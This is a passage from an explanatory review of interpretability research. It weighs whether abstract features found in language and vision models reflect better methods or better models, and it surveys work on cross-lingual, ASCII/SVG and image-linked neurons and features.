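Both improved, and nobody has fully separated their contributions. Newer methods find clear features in small and old models that earlier searches missed, so those models already had some of the concepts that seemed to be missing. But the most abstract features reported so far come from larger models, and a model's features become more abstract during training. There is less evidence that single neurons become easier to understand as models grow.

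The question is hard to answer because models and methods changed at the same time. Anthropic's dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet contained a feature for sadness, while the search by Geva and colleagues four years earlier found no such neuron. But the two searches differed in model size, training data, the units they examined and computing power.

### Four combinations of model and method

Let *N*(model, method) be the number of abstract features that a method finds in a model. The total increase has two parts:

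*N*(new, new) − *N*(old, old) = [*N*(old, new) − *N*(old, old)] + [*N*(new, new) − *N*(old, new)]

The left bracket is the gain from using a better method on the same old model. The right bracket is the further gain from using that method on a better model. Suppose the old method finds 5 features in the old model and 10 in the new one, while the new method finds 50 and 200. If the method changes first, it accounts for 45 of the 195 added features, and the model accounts for the other 150. If the model changes first, it accounts for only 5, and the method accounts for 190. Both calculations are correct. They differ because the new method gains more from the better model than the old method does, so neither change has a single percentage share of the increase.

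Nobody has made such counts, because studies differ in what they call a feature and in which layers they search. The results so far fill the four cells only roughly:

| | Reading the top texts of single neurons | Dictionaries and related methods |
|---|---|---|
| Older or smaller models | Mostly words and grammar, with some topics | Legal terms, plural nouns for people, the concept of a boss in five languages |
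| Newer or larger models | About the same share of understandable neurons as in small models | Sadness, sarcastic praise, errors in code |

The bottom left cell comes from the ordinary models in the SoLU experiments, where the share stayed at about a third in models with 1 to 64 layers. "Older or smaller" refers to ability more than date. Pythia came out in 2023, but the versions below have 70 million to 1 billion parameters, so they are all smaller than GPT-2 XL.

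### New searches of old models

The clearest case of a better method finding what an earlier one missed comes from InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014. Researchers had catalogued the neurons in its early layers by hand. The best understood were the curve detectors, which each respond to curves at a particular angle, but some angles had no corresponding neuron. Gorton (2024), in *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, trained sparse autoencoders on five early layers and measured how the resulting features responded to artificial curves of many angles and radii. Some features closely matched the known neurons, while others responded to the missing angles.

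This result suggests that the methods improved, because the model had not changed. Before using a popular copy of InceptionV1 made for newer software, Gorton corrected a slight difference from the original in one normalisation step, which had significantly changed the model's behaviour.

Curves also suit this test unusually well. Because angles form a complete series, researchers can list the detectors that ought to exist and see which are missing. Topics have no such order, so finding neurons for Japan and Canada gives no reason to expect one for Christmas.

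The dictionaries also separated the meanings of some polysemantic neurons. One neuron responded to curves at two very different angles. Gorton's dictionary divided it mainly into three features, one for each angle and one for both. Gorton trained two more dictionaries with stronger sparsity penalties to check whether the combined feature was an autoencoder error. The combined feature became weaker and the other two became stronger, which suggests that it was an error. Another neuron, which earlier researchers could not categorise, contributed to several features, including ones for colour contrast and for changes in brightness at different angles.

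Gorton describes the work as a very early report that gives examples instead of a systematic count. The curves it studies are also not abstract concepts. Some of InceptionV1's layers consist of parallel branches, and Gorton at first trained dictionaries on one branch at a time, which can't fully capture features spread across branches. When Gorton trained a dictionary on a whole layer, even the feature most concentrated on the branch with the curve detectors had about 20% of its positive weight in other branches. A follow-up, *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025), gives examples of superposition across layers, which a dictionary for one layer can't fully capture.

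The evidence from small text-only models is less dramatic. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (2023), Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues trained dictionaries on Pythia models with 70 million and 410 million parameters. They scored the resulting features with the automated method OpenAI had used on GPT-2 XL. In the early layers, the features scored much higher than random directions, individual entries of the residual stream, and directions from two older statistical methods. The advantage shrank with depth and almost disappeared in the last layer.

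The team published the first five features of one dictionary. Their order in the dictionary is arbitrary, so nobody had picked them for being impressive:

| Description by GPT-4 | Score |
|---|---|
| Parts of names, especially last names | 0.33 |
| Actions performed by a subject or object | −0.11 |
| The letter "W" and words beginning with it | 0.55 |
| The number 5, and more weakly some names and nouns | 0.57 |
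| Legal terms and references to court cases | 0.19 |

Only the legal feature is about a topic, and its description predicted its activations poorly. The feature for the letter "W" scored almost three times as high. A high average score therefore means that a dictionary contains features that are easy to describe, but those features may not be abstract.

Cunningham and colleagues examined a few features more closely, including three that respond to apostrophes in different contexts. They counted the tokens on which each feature fired. This works only for features that fire on a small set of tokens, so it would have missed a sadness feature even if the dictionary had contained one. The most context-dependent of their examples predicts a closing bracket, using features in earlier layers for the dates, acronyms and phrases that tend to appear in brackets. Like the quotation cell from 2015, it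 is tied to punctuation and does not respond to what the enclosed words mean.

Most of these comparisons were with entries of the residual stream, which the team found no easier to understand than random directions. In the MLP layers, where the neurons are, many features were easier to understand than the neurons, but many others never became active. In a dictionary with twice as many features as neurons, sometimes fewer than half of the features were active enough to score.

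Larger dictionaries continue to capture more structure in GPT-2 Small. *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025) lists eight dictionaries for the same layer, with 768 to 98,304 features. Reconstruction error fell with each doubling in size, from 2.72 to 1.14 overall, but the first doubling reduced it by 18% and the last by only 6%. Some of the added features are probably narrower versions of earlier ones, so the falling error doesn't show how many abstract concepts remain to be found.

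The study that comes closest to filling all four cells with one test is by Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*. They trained dictionaries on GPT-2 Small and on a series of models that share GPT-4's design, including GPT-4 itself. They then collected 61 yes-or-no tasks about properties such as sentiment and the language of a text. For each task, they looked for the single feature that best predicted the answer using

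*p* = 1 / (1 + exp(−*wz* − *b*))

where *z* is the feature's value before the step that silences most features, *w* and *b* are fitted numbers, and *p* is the predicted probability of a "yes". They repeated this with single entries of the residual stream. The best dictionary features beat the best entries in both GPT-2 Small and the GPT-4 models. The newer method therefore helped with old and new models alike.

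This test does not settle the question about neurons, because entries of the residual stream are not neurons. The tasks also cover only concepts that the team thought of. The team recorded GPT-2 Small's activity three quarters of the way through the model and GPT-4's five sixths of the way through, so comparing the two models' scores would be less fair than comparing the two methods within one model.

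### Do stronger models have clearer features?

In a 2021 interview about his work on CLIP, Chris Olah said that weak models often tangle many things together in their representations, and that features often become "crisper" as models improve. He suggested that a weak model may have too few neurons to represent its concepts separately, or may be unable to compute the right concepts and so use worse ones. But he also noted that a larger model has more concepts worth representing, so polysemantic neurons might never disappear.

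Olah's best evidence was an experiment with a video game. In *Understanding RL Vision*, Hilton and colleagues (2020) trained a vision network to play CoinRun, in which a character has to jump over obstacles and enemies to reach a coin in randomly generated levels. They proposed the "diversity hypothesis", that a model tends to develop understandable features at a given level of abstraction if, and only if, its training data is diverse enough at that level. A network can memorise a few levels of the game, but when trained on thousands it has to recognise coins and enemies wherever they appear.

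To test this, the team trained networks on different numbers of levels, two for each number. Two researchers then judged eight features from each network by whether they focused consistently on the same objects and affected the network's prediction of success in a sensible way. Averaged over both networks and both researchers, the results were:

| Training levels | New levels completed | Features judged understandable |
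|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 20% |
| 300 | 67% | 13% |
| 1,000 | 74% | 14% |
| 3,000 | 90% | 35% |
| 10,000 | 97% | 68% |
| 30,000 | 99% | 85% |
| 100,000 | 99% | 84% |

The method was the same throughout, so the increase must come from the networks, unless it comes from the judges' expectations. The judges weren't told the number of levels but could sometimes guess it, and the team stopped judging when the trend seemed clear. The judgements were also noisy. For one network trained on 100 levels, one researcher's figure was 52.5% and the other's was 8.75%. Hilton and colleagues called the hypothesis "highly unproven".

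The networks trained on 100 levels were strong on those levels, completing over 99.9% of them, but what they had learned did not generalise. The hypothesis is therefore more specific than Olah's general point about strength. By the same logic, a language model trained on recipes, sermons, novels and shop adverts that mention Christmas would be more likely to represent what these have in common than a model trained only on product reviews. Even if so, the hypothesis is about features rather than neurons, and the features in the experiment were weighted combinations of the network's channels.

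A much larger experiment tested single units directly and found no benefit from scale. In *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023) compared nine vision models with 6.8 million to 89 million parameters. They showed participants nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that weakly activated it, then asked which of two new images activated the unit more. More than 1,900 people gave over 130,000 answers about 767 units.

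All the models scored about 80%. None was clearly easier to understand than the oldest, InceptionV1 (which the team calls GoogLeNet), and the two newest designs did slightly worse. More training data didn't raise the average either. Two of the models were versions of CLIP pre-trained on 400 million samples, compared with about one million for the ordinary classifiers. *Measuring Per-Unit Interpretability at Scale Without Humans* (Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel, 2024) presents an automated version of the test that agrees well with the human answers. According to a companion page, Brendel Group's *Measuring Mechanistic Interpretability at Scale Without Humans*, the automated test also reproduces the ranking of the models.

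This is evidence against the idea that single units automatically become clearer in better models, but it doesn't apply directly to abstract neurons, for two reasons. First, the test measures how predictable a unit is, so a unit that detects green patches could score as well as CLIP's Spider-Man neuron. Second, the averages hide a difference between layers. In both CLIP models, later layers were much easier to understand than earlier ones, and this pattern was much weaker in the same designs trained on the smaller dataset. The abstract neurons Goh and colleagues described were in a late layer. CLIP's training may therefore have made late units clearer and early ones less clear. Its data was more varied, as the diversity hypothesis requires, but its training task was also different, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two.

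The evidence from language models is also mixed. Sparse probing found that some specialised neurons appear only above a certain model size, but OpenAI's automated descriptions predicted neurons' activations less well in larger models.

### The same model at different stages of training

Comparing a model with earlier versions of itself removes many of these complications, because its design, training data and task stay the same. Bayazit, Mueller and Bosselut (2025), in *Crosscoding Through Time*, did this for three text-only models with about a billion parameters each: Pythia, OLMo and BLOOM. They used a crosscoder, which is a sparse autoencoder that learns one dictionary for several networks at once. For three saved versions of a model, it computes

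*f* = ReLU(*E*₁*x*₁ + *E*₂*x*₂ + *E*₃*x*₃ + *b*)

*x*′ₖ = *D*ₖ*f* + *c*ₖ

where *x*ₖ is the activity of version *k* on the same text. The feature activations *f* are common to all three versions, but each version has its own directions *D*ₖ. Researchers can therefore follow one feature through training instead of trying to match features from separate dictionaries.

The team then estimated how much each version used a feature to make verbs agree with their subjects. Let *e*ₖ be the change in the model's preference for the right verb when the feature's activation is set to zero in version *k*. The feature's share for that version is

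|*e*ₖ| / (|*e*₁| + |*e*₂| + |*e*₃|)

These are some of the features they found in Pythia after it had trained on 1 billion, 4 billion and 286 billion tokens:

| What the feature responds to | 1 billion | 4 billion | 286 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fragment "-ans", as in "vans" | 0.53 | 0.33 | 0.15 |
| The singular noun "woman" | 0.55 | 0.10 | 0.34 |
| Plural nouns for people, such as "students" | 0.02 | 0.68 | 0.30 |
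| Nouns formed from verbs, such as "performance" | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.82 |
| Prepositions | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

The early version relied more on particular words and fragments, and the later ones on general categories. Pythia's accuracy on the grammar test rose from about 50% to over 90% between 128 million and 4 billion training tokens, then hardly changed. Its features continued to become more general, which measuring accuracy alone would not have shown. OLMo's features also continued to become more general, up to 3 trillion tokens.

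These results support the view that the models improved, since the method was the same for every version. But much of the change happened early in training, a stage that finished models have already passed, so the results are weaker evidence about the difference between GPT-2 XL and Llama. The team also labelled the features by hand, and early features were harder to label, which could make the early model look more primitive than it was.

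The same experiments produced some of the most abstract features found in small models. One feature in BLOOM responds to words for a boss or chief in English, French, Spanish, Portuguese and Hindi. Its shares were 0.36, 0.36 and 0.28 after 6, 55 and 341 billion tokens, so the model seems to have used it from early in training. But the crosscoder calculates the feature's activation from all three versions together, so we can't tell from the texts that activate it whether the earliest version alone already connected all five languages. Bayazit and colleagues also suspect that they found this concept because the noun is prominent in their test sentences.

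This is a direction in a model smaller than GPT-2 XL, and it responds to one concept in two scripts. Nanda warned that conceptual features might need much larger models. If that warning was about features in general, it was probably too pessimistic, though BLOOM was trained on many languages and GPT-2 XL mainly on English.

### When a better method and a larger model have the same effect

Sometimes either a larger model or a larger dictionary is enough to find abstract features. *SAIF* (2025) looked for features that respond to instructions, such as a request to translate a sentence into French. In Gemma 2 2B, a dictionary with about 16,000 features produced almost no understandable features for a given prompt, but one with about 65,000 worked well. In the larger Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, even the smallest dictionary was enough. The larger dictionary showed that the 2B model had these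 features too, but someone with only the small dictionary would have concluded that only the larger models had them.

A better method can make a similar difference for neurons. Arora and colleagues closed the gap between neurons and dictionary features by switching to RelP, while keeping the model and task the same.

Larger models are harder to search in at least one way. In the series of models related to GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that larger models needed larger dictionaries to reach the same reconstruction error with 32 active features per token. This is compatible with the results for instructions, which are common and may be especially distinct in a capable model. Reconstruction error depends on everything the layer represents, including rare concepts that a smaller model may not have learned, so a dictionary of fixed size leaves out more of a larger model.

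The part of a model's activity that a dictionary fails to reconstruct can matter a great deal. When Gao and colleagues replaced GPT-4's activity in one layer with the reconstruction from a dictionary of 16 million features, its predictions became only as good as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computation. A more common measure credits the dictionary with preserving 98.2% of the model's performance, but its baseline is setting the activity to zero, which does so much damage that even a poor dictionary scores high. If the missing part includes what makes GPT-4 better than weaker models, searches of the newest models may underestimate how abstract their features are.

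### Why abstract units can look less clear

Small and large models may have different kinds of neurons even if people find about the same share understandable in each. Suppose judges recognise 40% of neurons with simple meanings but only 20% of those with abstract ones. If 10% of a small model's neurons are abstract, the judges will call 38% of all its neurons understandable. If 40% of a large model's neurons are abstract, the figure for that model will be only 32%, even though abstract neurons are four times as common in it. These numbers are invented, and nobody has measured the two recognition rates. Elhage and colleagues raised the same possibility when SoLU's benefit shrank in their 64-layer model.

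Abstract concepts are harder to recognise partly because more descriptions fit the same examples. Suppose a judge considers 1,000 wrong descriptions of a unit. If each has a 1% chance of fitting any given example, two examples are enough to rule out nearly all of them. This is roughly the situation with a unit that responds to one word. But if the unit responds to broken promises, "disappointment", "conflict" and "family trouble" fit many of the same passages. If each wrong description has an 80% chance of fitting any given example, about 1,000 × 0.8²⁰ ≈ 12 will still fit all of the top 20. The judge would need 31 examples to bring the expected number below one.

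Weaker activations make the task even harder. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated their experiment on an ordinary classifier and a version of CLIP, using slightly less extreme test images but the same nine strongest and nine weakest reference images. Participants' accuracy fell sharply even when the new test images came from the top and bottom 1% of activations. The team found no separate group of images at these levels that might have had a different meaning. Participants had apparently learned what the most extreme images looked like without learning what the unit responded to in general.

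Some features are also easier to recognise from their effect on the next token than from the text that activates them. Cunningham and colleagues gave this as one possible reason why their dictionaries seemed to lose their advantage in late layers. The language model that described the features received only the text that activated them.

Olah expected a different limit, with models becoming easier to understand as their concepts improved, until the concepts became too unfamiliar for people to follow. There is no good evidence yet of where that point is, and the short passages used to study features may limit the research first. Cunningham and colleagues scored features on fragments of 64 tokens, and Gao and colleagues ran GPT-4 on passages of the same length, which they said might be too short to show its most interesting behaviour. A passage of 64 tokens, or about 50 English words, is enough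 for a model to detect that a character is angry, but seldom enough to detect that the character has just broken a promise made three chapters earlier.

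## Are concepts in text-only models as general as those in CLIP?

Concepts in text-only models seem to be more general than those in CLIP across languages. Text-only models contain features, and at least one known neuron, that respond to a concept in several scripts. Researchers did not find this in CLIP. A text-only model can also caption pictures with one added trained layer, and some of its neurons then help name what is in the picture. It is less clear whether text-only models connect the word "eye" with an eye drawn in typed characters, because researchers found this connection in models that accept images.

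### Different forms of a concept in text

CLIP can see the same concept in a photograph, a drawing or a written word. The closest equivalent for a text-only model is a concept expressed in translations, paraphrases or pieces of code that share few tokens. Text can also depict a concept through ASCII art or instructions for drawing it.

A language model learns directly from dictionaries and translated web pages that "horse" and "cheval" mean the same thing. Translation is still a fair test, because CLIP similarly learned from captions that a picture and a name belong together.

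A result is direct evidence about text-only models only if the model never learned from images. This rules out Claude 3 Sonnet, which accepts images even though its dictionary came from text. Claude 3.5 Haiku is harder to classify. Anthropic announced it as a text-only model, with image input to follow. Anthropic's *Release Notes* (2025) date the text-only release to 4 November 2024 and the addition of image input to 24 February 2025. But Google Cloud's *Claude 3.5 Haiku* lists the version dated 22 October 2024 as accepting images. If Anthropic did not change the weights, the model must have learned from images before its release. The release notes don't describe its training data, so it is safest to assume that Haiku is not a text-only model.

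### Concepts shared between languages

Some of the best evidence comes from models that are certainly text-only. The "hot" neuron in Llama 3.1 8B received credit on prompts in nine languages, and BLOOM has a feature for a boss or chief in five languages. Researchers have also found features in Llama 3 8B for grammatical concepts that many languages share. Harrasse, Draye and colleagues trained their own models on different mixtures of languages and found that the models used very similar features across languages (*Tracing Multilingual Representations in LLMs with Cross-Layer Transcoders*, 2025).

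The most detailed experiment used Claude 3.5 Haiku. Anthropic summarised the result as evidence of a conceptual space that languages share. Its researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese, and traced each answer with a cross-layer transcoder. They found separate groups of features for the operation (finding an opposite), for the word it applied to, and for the language. They then replaced one group at a time:

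| Features removed | Features added | Haiku's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Opposites | Synonyms, from an English prompt | A synonym of "small" in the prompt's language |
| Small size | Heat, from an English prompt | The opposite of "hot" in the prompt's language |
| The prompt's language | Another language | The opposite of "small" in the other language |

The added features for synonyms and heat came from English prompts but also worked in French and Chinese, so the model must use them in a similar way in all three languages. However, the synonym features were added at six times their normal strength, and the answer changed only at about four times. Of the 27 features in the shared groups, 20 were active on all three prompts, but only 10 were influential enough to appear in the simplified circuit for every language. English also had a special role, because the shared features for large size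 promoted the English word more directly than the French or Chinese one.

To find out how common such sharing is, the researchers recorded which features were active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, and calculated

overlap = (features active in both) / (features active in either)

If two versions each activate 300 features and share 100 of them, the overlap is 100/500, or 0.2. The baseline was the overlap between unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Translations overlapped most in the middle layers, while features near the input and output were mostly specific to one language. Haiku's features overlapped more across languages than a smaller model's did, especially between Chinese and the two European languages.

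This measure can't distinguish a shared topic from a shared meaning. A feature for astronomy would count as shared even if the two paragraphs made opposite claims about the same star. Numbers and names that stay the same in translation would also raise the overlap. The experiment with opposites is better evidence of a shared concept, but it covers far fewer cases.

Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *The Emergence of Abstract Thought in Large Language Models Beyond Any Language*, compared 20 open models, of which all but Gemma 3 4B are text-only. They use "neuron" for any row or column of a weight table, which includes much more than the hidden units of MLP layers. They counted a row or column as related to a language if removing it changed the model's output by more than a threshold on text in that language. They then calculated

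shared ratio = (number related to all six languages) / (average number "exclusive" to one language)

The languages were English, Chinese, Thai, French, German and Swahili. Often fewer than 1% of the rows and columns were related to any given language. The ratio rose with each generation of a model family, and its average correlation with multilingual test scores was 0.92 within groups of similar models. Some of these groups are very small (the 7-billion-parameter Qwen group has three models), but the pattern also held across families.

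The meaning of the ratio is less certain. Chen and colleagues count a row that matters in every language except Swahili as "exclusive" to each of the other five. Better training in Swahili could therefore raise the ratio even if the model's concepts did not become more abstract. A row that matters in all six languages could also handle something basic, such as punctuation. When the team removed the shared rows and columns, the models became much worse at predicting text, whereas removing the same number at random had little effect. This is good evidence that languages share important parts of a model, but not that any of those parts represents a particular concept.

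### Pictures made of characters

Drawings made of text are closer to the variety of inputs that CLIP's neurons respond to. *Visual Features Across Modalities* (Tarng, Goel and Kauvar, 2025) used ASCII art, which arranges typed characters into a picture, and SVG, a code that describes a picture as shapes with positions and sizes. The team had Claude draw simple faces in both, deleted any comments that named the parts, and recorded the features active in Claude 3.5 Haiku. One feature from a dictionary for a middle layer responded to the @ signs that served as eyes in the ASCII face, the circles that served as eyes in the SVG face, and descriptions of eyes in several languages.

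A model that only matches words gets very little help from SVG. In one of the faces, the mouth is a curve from (30, 60) to (70, 60), bending towards (50, 80). In SVG, the second coordinate is the distance down from the top of the picture, so this is a smile. Changing the 80 to 40 would turn it into a frown, and changing it to 60 would make the mouth straight.

The eye feature depended on the rest of the drawing. It did not fire on an @ by itself, but the top two lines of an ASCII head were enough to activate it. In SVG, a circle for the face was enough. When the team moved the code for the eyes above the code for the face, the feature stopped firing on the eyes. The model reads from beginning to end, so it had not yet processed the face when it reached them. CLIP's image encoder receives the whole picture at once, so it doesn't have this limitation.

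The features also fired in the wrong places. The eye feature fired on the ears and nose of a dog in one drawing. When the team moved the curves that formed the dog's mouth and tail away from the eyes, the mouth feature fired most strongly on the dog's red collar. Strictly, these are false positives, but they are understandable because a rounded red shape near a pair of eyes could easily be a mouth.

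Steering features changed what the model drew. The team asked the base version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 (the model before its training as an assistant) to draw a face similar to an SVG example. Pushing a "say smile" feature below zero produced a frown, and intermediate strengths produced a straight mouth. Steering the same feature also turned an ASCII smile into a frown. Increasing a "say cat" feature added ears and whiskers.

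These results are preliminary, and Tarng and colleagues did not measure how often the features fire on unrelated text. They also tested mostly concrete things, such as eyes and wheels, so we don't know whether a feature for sadness would respond to a sad drawing. A text-only model might learn the same connections from SVG files with labels such as "left eye", but training on photographs may have helped Claude learn them. Running the same drawings through OLMo-7B, which has never received an image, would test whether text alone is enough.

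### A frozen text-only model that receives pictures

In 1688, William Molyneux asked the philosopher John Locke whether a blind person who gained sight would recognise objects known only by touch. Schwettmann, Chowdhury and colleagues (2023), in *Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers*, studied a similar situation in a language model. They used an existing system that combined two separately trained networks. One was BEIT, an image encoder that had learned from pictures without any text. The other was GPT-J, a text-only transformer with 6 billion parameters and 458,752 MLP neurons. The system produces a caption in three steps:

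1. BEIT divides the picture into 196 patches and computes a vector of 1,024 numbers for each.
2. A linear layer, which is a single table of weights, turns each vector into one of 4,096 numbers, the length that GPT-J uses for tokens.
3. GPT-J receives these vectors, followed by the words "A picture of", and continues the text.

Only the linear layer was trained on captioned images. It has about 4.2 million weights, less than 0.1% as many as GPT-J, whose weights stayed frozen.

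The linear layer does not seem to turn each patch into something like the word for its contents, which would have left GPT-J with ordinary text to process. The team found the five tokens closest to each of the layer's output vectors. For one patch of a picture of a snowboarder, these were "nav", "GY", "+++", "done" and "Sets". Across 1,000 pictures, such tokens fitted the pictures no better than the tokens closest to random vectors. The vectors could still contain the right information in directions that don't point towards any token, but GPT-J evidently had to do some of the work of turning that information into words.

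To find the neurons involved, the team gave each one a score for the first noun in GPT-J's caption:

score = *z* · ∂*y*/∂*z*

Here *z* is the neuron's value at an image patch, before the nonlinear function, *y* is the model's score for the noun, and ∂*y*/∂*z* is the slope of *y* with respect to *z*. This is a version of the shortcut that later did badly on the MLP outputs of GPT-2 Large, and Schwettmann and colleagues call it a rough heuristic. They took the 100 highest-scoring neurons for each picture and listed the ten tokens each neuron's output vector promoted most. They kept the neurons for which at least seven of the ten tokens were English words of three or more letters, which was about half of them. For example, one neuron in layer 14 promoted "horses", "racing" and "ponies".

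The team used two measures to test whether these words fitted the pictures. CLIPScore uses CLIP to rate how well a text matches a picture, and BERTScore rates how similar the text is to captions that people wrote.

| Text | CLIPScore | BERTScore |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons' words, paired with the wrong pictures | 21.74 | 0.363 |
| Neurons' words, paired with the right pictures | 23.43 | 0.385 |
| GPT-J's captions | 23.62 | 0.525 |

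The neurons' words had CLIPScores almost as high as the captions'. But the table uses only the best-scoring neuron for each picture, so it does not show how well a typical neuron scores. In the paper's supplement, the 20 highest-scoring neurons for one picture included neurons that promoted words for birds, aircraft, boats, insects and whales. Another neuron, which promoted the fragment "lihood" and the word "Advertisements", scored highly on several unrelated pictures.

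Other tests were more favourable. In 12 categories of object, the patches where the chosen neurons were most active matched the object's outline better than those for random neurons from the same layers. The team also picked the 20 neurons that appeared most often for each of ten kinds of picture. On new pictures, these neurons were more active for their own kind than for the others. Neurons that were simply active on every picture would have failed this test.

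Finally, the team switched off 6,400 of the highest-scoring neurons, about 1.4% of the total. This lowered the probability of the noun by 80% on average, while switching off the same number at random had little effect. GPT-J therefore uses these neurons to name what is in a picture. But the team had chosen them for their estimated effect on that noun. And because they were switched off together, the result doesn't show that the horse neuron alone determines whether the caption mentions a horse.

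CLIP's image encoder learned its Spider-Man neuron from pictures, and that neuron is part of the network that recognises them. In the combined system, a separate model, BEIT, does most of the visual recognition. Training adjusted the linear layer until GPT-J produced the right captions, so the layer learned to activate representations GPT-J already had. GPT-J's horse neuron had never received information from a picture before the layer connected GPT-J to BEIT, and GPT-J still cannot take pictures as input by itself.

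A single linear layer can rotate and stretch BEIT's space, but it can't give two pictures different vectors if BEIT gave them the same one, and it can't apply a different rule to each object. Much of the organisation must already have existed in the two networks. The experiment is therefore good evidence that GPT-J had general ways of representing things such as horses before it received any pictures.

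The finding is weaker evidence that the horse neuron is abstract, because the team identified the neurons' meanings from the words they promote and did not measure their activations on ordinary text. In text, the horse neuron might fire when "horse" is a likely next word but stay inactive throughout a long description of a horse.

### Neurons in later vision-language models

*Finding and Editing Multi-Modal Neurons in Pre-Trained Transformer* (Pan, Cao and colleagues, 2023) studied two later systems, LLaVA and InstructBLIP. LLaVA's developers connected CLIP's image encoder to a language model, then trained the language model further on pictures and text. InstructBLIP's developers left the language model frozen, as in the GPT-J system, but trained a transformer instead of one linear layer to connect it to the images.

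Pan and colleagues scored a neuron's contribution to a word as

score = *a* (*w* · *u*)

where *a* is the neuron's activation just before the word, *w* is its output vector and *u* is the vector that the model uses to score the word. This counts only a neuron's direct effect on the next word. The highest-scoring neurons were mostly in late layers, whereas Schwettmann and colleagues had found theirs mainly in layers 5 to 10 of GPT-J's 28. Both can be right, because a slope also includes effects that pass through later layers, and the two teams measured activations at different positions.

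When the systems described a church, one of LLaVA's highest-scoring neurons promoted "church", "churches" and the German "Kirche". One in InstructBLIP promoted "church" and part of its Russian equivalent. For each of several common nouns, the team also compared the top 100 neurons for each of five pictures containing the object. More than 20% of the neurons were in all five lists in LLaVA, and usually more than 40% were in InstructBLIP. This overlap is encouraging because the pictures differed while the noun stayed the same, but it does not show that the neurons detect the object. The score is higher for neurons whose output promotes the noun, whatever led the model to produce it.

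The same problem affects the team's test of specificity. The neurons contributed far more to related words than to random ones, but the related words were those that the neurons' output vectors promoted most, so the test is weak evidence about what makes the neurons fire. The team also added random noise to the output weights of five high-scoring neurons. This removed the noun from the caption or turned it into nonsense, while doing the same to five random neurons had no effect. The effect of the noise is proportional to a neuron's activation, so part of the difference may be that the chosen neurons were active and the random ones were not.

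In *Deciphering Functions of Neurons in Vision-Language Models*, Xu, Lan and colleagues (2025) recorded every MLP neuron in a 7-billion-parameter version of LLaVA as it processed 23,000 pictures with detailed descriptions. They classified each of the 352,256 neurons by the 50 examples that activated it most. They called an example multimodal if several image patches and several text tokens passed a cut-off.

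| Type of neuron | Share of neurons with at least 80% of examples of this type |
|---|---|
| Text | 14.2% |
| Visual | 5.4% |
| Multimodal | 5.5% |
| Weak response to both | 5.7% |

The remaining neurons had a mixture of examples. The clearest multimodal neurons were most common in the late layers and included ones for doughnuts, ties and aeroplanes. One neuron responded to words such as "walking" and "standing" and to the zebras in a picture, which is a more abstract connection than the one between a doughnut and its name.

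The 5.5% amounts to about 19,000 neurons, but not all of them are necessarily abstract. An example counts as multimodal even if the neuron responds to a dog in the picture and to commas in the description. Xu and colleagues say that the two responses usually concerned the same concept, but GPT-4o's descriptions of multimodal neurons had an average score of only 0.235. The text also followed the picture it described, so attention could carry information from the picture to the words. To show that a neuron responds to doughnuts in both pictures and text, researchers would need to test it on each separately.

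LLaVA can't show what its language model was like before it learned from images. The evidence is easier to compare when it is sorted by training:

| Language model | Learned from images? | Forms compared | Where the concept was found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | No | Nine languages | Single neuron |
| BLOOM | No | Five languages | Dictionary feature |
| GPT-J | No | Pictures and promoted words | Neurons, mostly tested in groups |
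| InstructBLIP's language model | No | Pictures and promoted words | Neurons |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | Probably | Languages, prose, ASCII art, SVG | Dictionary features |
| LLaVA | Yes | Pictures and text | Neurons |

### Do text and image models converge?

The success of a single linear layer suggests that image models and text models arrange concepts in similar ways. In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed the platonic representation hypothesis, which holds that different kinds of models are converging on similar representations because they all learn about the same world. One way to test it uses captioned pictures. For each picture, a vision model lists the most similar other pictures, and a language model lists the other captions most similar to that picture's caption. If each list has ten items and two of them correspond, the agreement is 0.2.

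Huh and colleagues found that better language models agreed more with vision models, but the agreement reached only about 0.16, where 1 would be perfect. Two unrelated models would score about 0.01 on 1,000 pictures with lists of ten, so 0.16 is far above chance, but most of the entries in the lists still differ. They left open whether the remaining disagreement is mainly noise or a real difference. A caption also omits most of what is in a picture, so the two models never have quite the same information. Some of the agreement could come from broad topics, since both models may put animals near animals without agreeing on finer distinctions.

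Separate text models also converge to some extent. Zada, Nastase and colleagues (2025), in *Brains and language models converge on a shared conceptual space*, used three BERT models, one trained only on English, one only on French and one only on Chinese. They gave each model *The Little Prince* in its own language, about 1,650 sentences. For each pair of models, they used half of the sentences to find the rotation that best matched one model's vectors to the other's, then tested it on the remaining half. The average correlation, measured relative to untrained models, rose from 0.054 in the first layer to 0.154 in the later middle layers, then fell to 0.116 in the last.

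The correlations are low, but the method may underestimate the similarity. If the vectors have 768 entries, as in the standard version of BERT, a rotation has about 295,000 adjustable values, and the method estimates them from only 825 sentences. None of the models had learned from translations between the languages, so the similarity must come from features the languages share and from similarities in what people write about in them.

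This convergence doesn't have to involve single neurons. Rotating a model's vectors preserves every distance between them, so the lists of similar captions stay the same, but each unit becomes a mixture of many of the original units. An image model and a text model could therefore represent exactly the same things as similar to Spider-Man, even if only the image model had a Spider-Man neuron.

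## How often do the methods invent concepts or miss them?

The methods often invent concepts and often miss them, but nobody knows the overall rate of either error, because measuring it would require a complete list of the concepts a model has. Researchers can measure errors only where they already know the answer. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a method shouldn't find abstract concepts in it. The first letter of every word is known, so researchers can check a feature for words beginning with L against the whole vocabulary. Sparse autoencoders have done badly on both kinds of test. Newer tools that translate a model's activity into English can describe themes that no dictionary entry covers, but a substantial share of their statements are false.

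### Dictionaries trained on random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained sparse autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on copies of these models with random weights. As a control, they also ran the trained models with fresh random noise in place of each token's vector, so the same word had a different vector each time it appeared.

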